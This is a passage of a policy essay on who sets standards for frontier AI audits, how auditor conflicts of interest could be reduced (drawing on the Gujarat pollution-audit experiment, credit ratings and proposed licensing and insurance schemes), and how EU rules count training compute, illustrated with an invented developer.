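NIST works much more openly. In its 2025 *Outline*, NIST asked the public to comment on a "zero draft" for a standard on AI testing, an early text meant to give formal committees a head start. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests every submitted model on the same unseen data and publishes the results (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2026). In August ANSI (2026) reported that NIST was also seeking comments on a draft evaluation framework.

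A non-binding January report published by NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards, and describes the American approach to writing them as "private sector-led". Government institutes also work together across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, published voluntary best-practice advice on third-party evaluators in July.

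### Developers, evaluators and insurers

Developers have written the most detailed texts, such as OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's scaling policy. The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies use outside assessors at two stages, first to check what a model can do and then whether the protections are adequate. The companies do this "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when an outside check is needed.

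Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, issued its first standard, AEF-1, for third-party assessments. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose who they are, what they examined, any limits on what they could access or publish, and any conflicts of interest. Their pay can't depend on the result, and they must be free to choose their methods.

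Under AEF-1, readers would learn of weaknesses in Marlow's test, such as the limited access Marlow allowed. Marlow could still pass with one attempt per server, because the standard covers how evaluators work and report but does not set a pass mark. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter one, detailed enough for auditors to act on.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that combines standards, audits and insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. They cover risks such as an attacker hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. Sensiba, an accounting firm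 that audits against AIUC-1, says AIUC updates it every quarter, far more often than formal committees usually update their standards. According to Desai, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, offer the certificate together with the profession's standard examination of data security. The package includes a new technical test every quarter.

An insurer has a good reason to write a strict standard, because it pays when a certified product fails. That reason is strongest for ordinary business losses, such as those caused by a customer service agent that leaks personal data, and weaker for a catastrophe, where the damage could far exceed what any policy covers. AIUC also benefits when more companies buy certificates.

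The people behind the standard have other interests in it. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, credits more than 60 corporate security leaders with developing the standard. Desai calls it "the reference standard for AI agents", and she may be right, but her firm sells the audits. Zeltser is more cautious, saying that a certificate's value will depend on the scheme's structure and governance, and on whether the market accepts it.

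### Four levels of assurance

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), show how carefully an auditor applied a standard.

| Level | Access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of a model, the option to switch off safety filters, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need expert effort to bring out; secret models; any deliberate concealment |
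| AAL-2, moderate | Months with key systems, samples of training logs, records of compute, safety documents and staff | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to every model, its internals and training data, and any decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if the compute records are good enough | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
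| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, logs that reveal tampering, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks have never thought of |

At AAL-1, Marlow's auditor could run the 60 trials but would have to trust Marlow's claim that the tested model was the one it planned to release. At AAL-2, the auditor would check this claim, repeat some of Marlow's own tests, and look for unfavourable results that Marlow had left out. At AAL-3, the auditor would also check whether Marlow was using a more dangerous model internally.

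A high level does not mean that a model is safe, because an auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that Marlow's safeguards are terrible. The levels also don't set a pass mark, so someone would still have to choose the 5% for Marlow and its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was possible immediately and AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. AAL-4 is for situations in which each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement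 between the United States and China.

Miles Brundage wrote the proposal with more than 30 researchers and governance experts. After seven years at OpenAI, he cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes frontier audits and helps develop standards for them. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't want to become a commercial auditor. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years.

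AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, several individuals and foundations, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. They also include AIUC, which would gain customers if audits became normal, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed auditors. Brundage says that no donor provides most of the money, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. The donors with a commercial or campaigning interest mostly want more auditing, so they have little reason to press AVERI to go easy on developers, but they may have a reason to overstate what audits can achieve. The levels partly guard against this, because each comes with a list of what auditors can't detect.

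### Who should decide what

| Drafter | Speed | Who takes part | Access to unreleased models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | About three years per standard | Experts sent by national standards bodies | None of its own | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
| JTC 21 | Missed a two-year deadline | Experts sent by European national bodies; unions and consumer groups without a vote | None of its own | Accepted standards give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
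| CAISI and NIST | Months | Government staff; NIST invites public comment | By agreement with developers | Voluntary |
| Developers | Days to months | Their own staff | Full, for their own models | California can enforce a framework that a large developer publishes under SB 53 |
| AI Evaluator Forum | One standard by January 2026 | Evaluation groups | Whatever a developer grants | By contract |
| AIUC | Quarterly updates | AIUC and corporate security staff | Products that customers submit | By contract |

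The drafters with the most legal authority know the least about unreleased models, and developers know the most. That is a good reason to let developers draft the test conditions, because an outsider who picks the wrong test harness may declare a dangerous model safe. OpenAI's guide is more useful to an evaluator of frontier models than anything the formal committees have published.

But developers have no special knowledge of how many hacked servers the public should tolerate, so government would set the pass mark under the licensing scheme described earlier. Legislators may choose a bad number, especially at first, but they can put it in a rule that expires, and voters can see who chose it.

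Whoever sets the pass mark should also have a say in the budget, because the budget depends on attackers' resources as well as on how the model works. A developer could propose a harness, and the auditor should be free to use a better one. A public body could decide how much effort the test must allow for. If it decided that a determined criminal would try each server ten times, Marlow's model would get in 18% of the time and fail the test.

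## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

An auditor who is free to use a better harness still needs a reason to use it. Under the developer-pays model, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds serious faults may lose a customer.

The largest developers will soon choose more of their own auditors. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. By January 2028, when Illinois starts to require annual audits, the firms these companies pick now will have the most experience and a strong case for keeping the work. ARI (2026) and other groups had already told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments cover only what companies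 allow, and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

### From selection to renewal

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, wants an audit of its new model. It approaches several firms and picks one, perhaps because that firm is the most expert or because all of its previous clients passed. The two sides negotiate a fee, and a low fee limits how many trials the auditor can run. Their contract sets which models, records and staff the auditor can see. The auditor writes the finding after Marlow has had a chance to comment, and the contract determines how much of it the public can read. Both sides know from the start that Marlow will decide a year later whether to hire the same firm again.

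Others could make these decisions. A regulator could assign an auditor and pay it from a common fund, a government could send its own staff, or an insurer could demand an audit before covering Marlow.

| Step | Developer pays | Regulator assigns | Government tests | Insurer requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer | Regulator, possibly by lot | Agency uses its own staff | Insurer picks or approves the auditor |
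| Fee | Developer and auditor negotiate | Regulator fixes it and pays from a common fund | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Insurer pays and recovers the cost in the premium |
| Access | Contract | Law | Agreement or law | A condition of cover |
| Finding | Auditor | Auditor, with a second team repeating some tests | Agency | Auditor, who reports to the insurer |
| Publication | Contract | Regulator | Agency | Insurer and developer, who may prefer secrecy |
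| Renewal | Developer | Regulator assigns again | Law or agreement | Insurer, when the policy ends |

There are good reasons to give Marlow a say in selection and access. It knows which firms understand its systems, it can start within weeks, and it can check an auditor's security before handing over a valuable model. The company that creates the risk also pays to have it checked. These reasons don't justify letting Marlow control publication or renewal.

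Refusing money from the developer, Marlow, removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. A non-profit evaluator funded by donations still needs Marlow's permission to test an unreleased model, and Marlow can refuse next time.

### When leniency pays

Suppose the auditor discovers that Marlow's model misses the standard. Let *F* be the value of the future fees it could lose by failing Marlow, and *q* the chance of losing them. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches a false pass, and *P* the penalty, including fines, a lost licence and lost customers. Leniency pays when

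*q* × *F* > *p* × *P*.

Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of losing $20 million in fees if it fails a model that should fail, an expected loss of $12 million. If it passes the model instead, it has a 5% chance of a $50 million penalty, an expected loss of $2.5 million. The auditor is therefore $9.5 million better off on average if it passes the model.

Reformers can change any of the four numbers:

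| Rule | Expected cost of failing Marlow | Expected cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $12 million | $2.5 million |
| The penalty rises to $200 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| A second team raises the chance of detection to 20% | $12 million | $10 million |
| Outside selection cuts the chance of losing the fees to 10% | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Outside selection and a second team | $2 million | $10 million |

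With these figures, quadrupling the penalty isn't enough to make honesty the better choice. It may not be possible either, because an audit firm with $15 million in assets can't pay a $200 million fine. Having an outside party choose the auditor is enough on its own, but only by a narrow margin. Adding a second team makes honesty a much better choice.

The inequality leaves out professional pride, and many auditors would report the failure whatever the consequences for them. It also treats all leniency as lying, but an auditor can be lenient without writing anything false. Marlow's auditor could allow one attempt per server instead of ten, or stop the test while the score was still rising. The auditor could defend each of these choices, so a regulator would struggle to punish them and *p* would stay low.

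Concern for its reputation discourages an auditor from being lenient with the clients who pay it. If customers and investors rely on its reports, a scandal could cost it far more than any fine. This protection is strongest in a large accounting firm with thousands of clients, where no single client matters much. It is weaker for a specialist evaluator with only two developers as clients, which loses half its income if one leaves.

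### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to give some plants a different audit system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and new certification every two years, and each team could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

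Everyone involved nevertheless agreed that the audits were unreliable. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for the 2009 and 2010 audit years. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

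- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but these "back-checks" came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

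Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because passing by a wide margin would have looked suspicious.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports on plants that were its customers with its reports on plants that weren't.

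About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report.

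Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without assignment, an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient, even if someone sometimes checked its work. A plant could also pay an assigned auditor on the side if no one did back-checks. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped independently, though not from a randomized comparison.

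The conflict in Gujarat closely resembles the one in AI, but the remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a wastewater reading ten days later, whereas a developer may have changed its model by then. A second team could repeat Marlow's 60 server trials if Marlow had to keep a copy of the model the auditor tested. The team would find it harder to check a judgement that Marlow's managers take safety seriously, because two competent teams could honestly disagree.

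Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, far more than can audit a frontier developer. Most importantly, its regulator could shut down a plant. Under the White House accord, honest audits would go to companies that have promised to act on them voluntarily, and the Gujarat results give no reason to expect the same improvement if no one can impose a penalty.

A low fee is a warning sign in AI audits too. A developer that pays $50,000 has probably bought much less than the basic audit that Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 or more.

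### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Some agencies charge the investors who use their ratings, while others charge the issuer, the borrower whose debt they rate. An agency paid by the issuer has the same conflict of interest as Marlow's auditor.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies on whether this conflict affects ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had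 more business at stake.

Strobl and Xia's result is what the inequality predicts, since more business at stake means a larger *F*. It is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned companies to agencies at random, and the companies that bring in the most business may differ in other ways. Griffin and Tang's result suggests that AI audit firms could take an inexpensive precaution by separating the people who win clients from the people who write the findings.

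Enough borrowers default for investors to learn, over several years, which credit ratings were wrong. AI audits have no comparable record of catastrophes, so an auditor that underestimates the risk of one may look competent for a long time.

American reforms of auditing and ratings mostly left clients free to choose who audits or rates them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an oversight board that can fine auditors and decides who can audit public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, testified in favor of compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee after a poor rating, but it could still choose another agency next time. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew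 of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Licensing private verifiers

Many proposals for AI would keep private auditors but make them answer to a government. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two influential versions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold responsible for safety. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to the supervision of banks. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation for IVOs, the licensed verifiers described earlier.

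Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them, and that a law written today will soon be outdated. Competing IVOs could continually improve their tests, while the government judged whether the results were good enough. This is a strong argument for keeping test methods out of statutes. The benefit of competition is less certain, because the customers are developers, who may prefer the IVO that is cheapest or easiest to satisfy. The government has to notice when an IVO becomes too lenient, which requires some of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

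#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July, has the most detailed licensing rules. It provides for two types of outside check.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer could still hire a different auditor the next year.

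A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and protections were adequate, including for models used only internally. An official in the Commerce Department would license IVOs under rules on conflicts of interest. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources, and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval.

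The developer would then pick from the licensed IVOs. The July text's provisions on IVOs don't specify who pays them or how much, but LawAI expects that developers would typically select and pay under this and similar schemes.

A developer's choice of IVO matters because the bill's standard is loose. Protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could weigh these differently, and a developer could hire the one whose approved methods suited it better.

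At later steps, the developer would have less control than it has today. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could ask for a review of any redaction. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. If officials ordered these assessments often and unpredictably, they would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

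The penalty for a false pass is the weakest part of the scheme. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury, and the people suing would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would risk a billion-dollar claim for an audit fee. But with near-total immunity, an IVO's main risk would be losing its licence.

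The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom praises the power to revoke as a way to hold verifiers accountable without writing one testing method into law. The threat of losing a licence should discourage false passes, though it might also lead IVOs to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

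The July bill has been in committee since its introduction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since produced a revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July bill's other lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision.

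The July text would have overridden new state rules on frontier audits. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's law among those it would have overridden. Hashim and colleagues say the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so a state could still require a stricter arrangement if Congress lets developers choose their own IVOs.

#### California, Connecticut and Illinois

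California's SB 813 would originally have given AI developers a shield against lawsuits for harm if they were certified as meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. LawAI reports that this proposal failed. The version California enacted only calls for a state agency to convene working groups on IVO standards.

A liability shield makes lenient verification more dangerous because the people harmed cannot sue. If Marlow got its certificate from a careless verifier and its model then damaged a hospital's records, the hospital would bear the loss. The shield would also make developers willing to pay more for an easy certificate.

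The AI law Connecticut passed this spring offers developers a smaller reward. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs for a multiyear pilot. A certificate will help a developer in court but won't protect it completely, so a judge can still hear evidence that the verifier did poor work. The pilot should produce useful information about how IVOs behave, but the developers with the most to hide have little reason to seek a certificate.

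Illinois removes that option by requiring large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. Gujarat similarly required plants to submit audit reports or face closure, but auditors still filed false ones. A deadline ensures that an audit takes place, but the audit's honesty will depend much more on who can replace the auditor and how often somebody checks the auditor's work.

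### Insurance instead of licensing

LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to developer-paid IVOs. An insurer loses money if its assessment of a developer is too generous.

Suppose Marlow must buy $500 million of cover, and its insurer thinks there is a 0.2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected payout is $1 million a year. If a lax audit missed a fault that raises the chance to 1%, the expected payout is actually $5 million. On average, the insurer pays out $4 million a year more than it expected, even if nobody discovers that the auditor was lax. The insurer therefore has a reason, which developers often lack, to choose a strict auditor.

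That reason is weaker for the largest disasters. If Marlow's model caused $20 billion of damage, the insurer would pay its $500 million, and the victims or the public would have to bear most of the rest. The insurer would pay the same amount if the damage were twice as large. Insurers are also tempted to compete on price when losses are rare, because a careless insurer can collect premiums for years before a claim arrives.

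Insurers have also been moving away from these risks, and some exclude harm from AI altogether. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to insure them. Legislators could instead reduce the required amount until insurers agreed to sell it, but the insurers would then have less money at stake and less reason to be strict.

Compulsory insurance might bring some insurers back, because it would guarantee them customers. But insurers would want reliable audits before setting a price, so insurance would depend on competent auditors and couldn't replace them. For catastrophes, a public body has to decide how much risk to accept, even if an insurer also has money at stake.

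### Too few auditors, and too few clients

All of these schemes need people who can audit a frontier developer, and most of those people work for the developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes this shortage into account. Its IVO requirement would begin a year after the government first licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on a client, so developers would not need an assessment if no applicant qualified. An IVO could also hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for their work.

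Requiring auditors to be independent of the industry makes the shortage worse. Brundage, for example, used to work at OpenAI, and a rule against any such experience would exclude many of the best candidates. A loose rule would admit people who still owned shares in a developer or hoped to return to one. A sensible compromise would ban such shareholdings and make former employees wait before auditing their old company, but let them audit its competitors immediately.

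There are also very few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) counted roughly five frontier developers. If each hired a different IVO, each of those IVOs would have one major client and could lose most of its income by failing that client. They would have little of the independence that a large accounting firm gets from having thousands of customers.

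The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent at this scale than building a private profession from scratch. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government testers don't need to win a developer's business, but their agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and hire enough of them to keep up with every release. Political leaders could also press the agency to approve a favoured company's model.

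A government could use private auditors without letting developers pick them. It could charge developers a levy, keep a short list of qualified firms, and draw one at random for each audit. Developers could object to a firm for a stated reason, such as poor security or work for a direct competitor, and the regulator would decide whether the objection was fair. A second firm or a government team could then repeat some of the tests.

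Cost wouldn't be the main obstacle. Suppose five developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, and repeating part of the work added another $5 million in total. The annual cost would be $30 million, or a levy of $6 million per developer. The top tier in the July bill covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so the levy would be less than 0.2% of such a company's average annual spending.

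Finding enough qualified people would be harder. With only two or three qualified firms, a random draw would often pick the auditor that the developer would have chosen anyway. Drawing at random would still be worthwhile, because the developer couldn't promise that firm next year's contract.

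## Who counts the compute

Whichever auditor examines Marlow will have to check how much compute its training used. In the EU, the rules that apply can depend on that figure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on a large scale, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Below that threshold, a developer has these duties only if the European Commission decides that its model is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones.

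### Two ways to count

Suppose Marlow trains a smaller model for the European market on 15 trillion tokens. The model has 100 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The total is therefore

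FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

which for Marlow gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, or 10% below the threshold. Marlow then trains the model further, to follow instructions and work through problems, which adds 15%. That brings the total to about 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should include only those parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion on each token would have the same count as Marlow's.

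The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. Marlow used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 13 days, or about 1.12 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the main run comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 45%, it comes to 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even without any later training.

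Both utilisation figures could be correct. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. A monitor on the chips would count this repeated work, but the formula based on parameters leaves it out. If repeated work made up 5 of the 45 percentage points, that would explain the difference between the figures.

In practice, the two methods often give different results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Epoch AI usually works from published details, so a developer with its own logs should do better.

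The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as it documents its assumptions. For a reported figure of 9 × 10²⁴, that allows a true total between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. The margin is reasonable for an estimate that Marlow makes before training, but the Commission cannot tell from the reported figure alone whether the model is above the threshold.

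### What goes into the total

The two formulas cover only the main training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, for creating training data and for other models that help with training, and somebody has to decide which of this counts. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The rule excludes compute used for tests that only measure the model, and for work that helps only by teaching the researchers something.

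The table adds some possible items separately to Marlow's 9 × 10²⁴. Each item, if counted, would be enough to put the model over the threshold.

| Item | FLOP | Total with this item | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training | 1.35 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Count |
| Generating 6 trillion tokens of private training data and keeping a tenth | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Count, including the discarded tokens |
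| A failed experiment whose results Marlow discards | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Leave out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Leave out |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | Leave out |

#### Failed runs

Leaving out failed experiments makes sense if the aim is to predict what a model can do, because a discarded experiment adds nothing to the model. The guidelines don't specifically cover a main run that crashes halfway, but by the same principle, Marlow would count the work up to the saved copy the run restarted from and leave out the work lost in the crash.

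#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that another model wrote. Marlow generated 6 trillion tokens with an earlier model of the same size, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and kept the best 600 billion. The guidelines count all 6 trillion because Marlow had to generate them to select the best.

The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. Marlow could perhaps take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP off its total by publishing the data. Few developers would want to give rivals such a valuable dataset, but one slightly over the threshold might consider it.

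Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data that other developers could reuse out of the compute count, partly because auditors may be unable to tell which model generated it. They acknowledged that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

#### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model can use far more compute attempting a task than training on the results. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in a practice game and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

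The guidelines have no separate rule for these attempts, but the compute used to generate them almost certainly counts, since the attempts contribute to the model's abilities and resemble private synthetic data. Developers can leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

This matters more as developers shift compute from the main run to later training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, one part of later training, training on example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as the main run.

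#### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The guidelines count the compute the teacher uses to produce private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Marlow could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher, release only the student, and report a total below 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is hard to decide how much of a teacher's training compute to count toward each student, especially if the teacher has several. But excluding that compute is still the largest gap in the counting rules, because the student may gain abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop on its own. The teacher might also be subject to the Act. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the developer uses it internally for a process essential to a product, and Marlow's lawyers and the Commission could disagree about whether teaching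 a student qualifies.

#### Number precision

Chips can store numbers at higher or lower precision, and halving the number of bits per number typically doubles a chip's speed. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This works well because, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained at high precision performs only slightly better than one trained at low precision.

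A hardware-based count can still be wrong if it uses the chip's peak speed for the wrong numerical precision. If Marlow trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit peak speed, it would report about half the true total.

#### Modified models

When a developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the new compute to its total. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Marlow's model, that would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that doesn't know Marlow's figure and can't estimate it can use a third of the legal threshold instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most modifications will fall below this limit.

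If two companies each added 30% in turn, both would stay under the threshold, although together they would have changed the model considerably. If a company merges several models into one, under the guidelines the total includes the compute that went into all of them.

### Where the thresholds are

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, so Marlow's smaller model would be far below both. SB 53 has no detailed counting rules like the Commission's. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue, and accountants have much more practice checking revenue than FLOP.

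The EU threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology (ai-act-law.eu).

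It's unclear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but regulators can examine only so many models, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and twice-yearly reviews, to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold may soon cover more models than they intended, since Epoch AI projects about 10 to 80 notable models above it by 2027.

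A threshold in factors of ten is a crude way to select models for a closer look, so it doesn't need a precise count. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track minor activities in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. Under their proposal, Marlow could leave out its later training, 13% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. Its count would then fall from 1.04 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴. That is sensible as a measure of risk, because the difference in compute hardly affects how safe the model is. But the duties are all or nothing, so the exemption would decide whether Marlow had them.

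### The developer and its cloud provider

Marlow has to count the compute first, because only Marlow knows its plans. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If Marlow expects to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, give its estimate to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it. If it expects to stay below that threshold, it must keep checking as training continues.

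Marlow can also argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, despite the count. While the Commission considers the argument, Marlow's duties still apply, and it can't rely on its safeguards to show that the model should be exempt. These rules are good because they stop a developer from using a dispute to delay its duties.

A developer's count is likely to be the most accurate available, because wasted chip time is expensive and its engineers monitor utilisation closely. But a developer such as Marlow gains from choosing a utilisation figure of 40% over 45%, or from deciding that a borderline activity was only an experiment, and few outsiders could prove it wrong.

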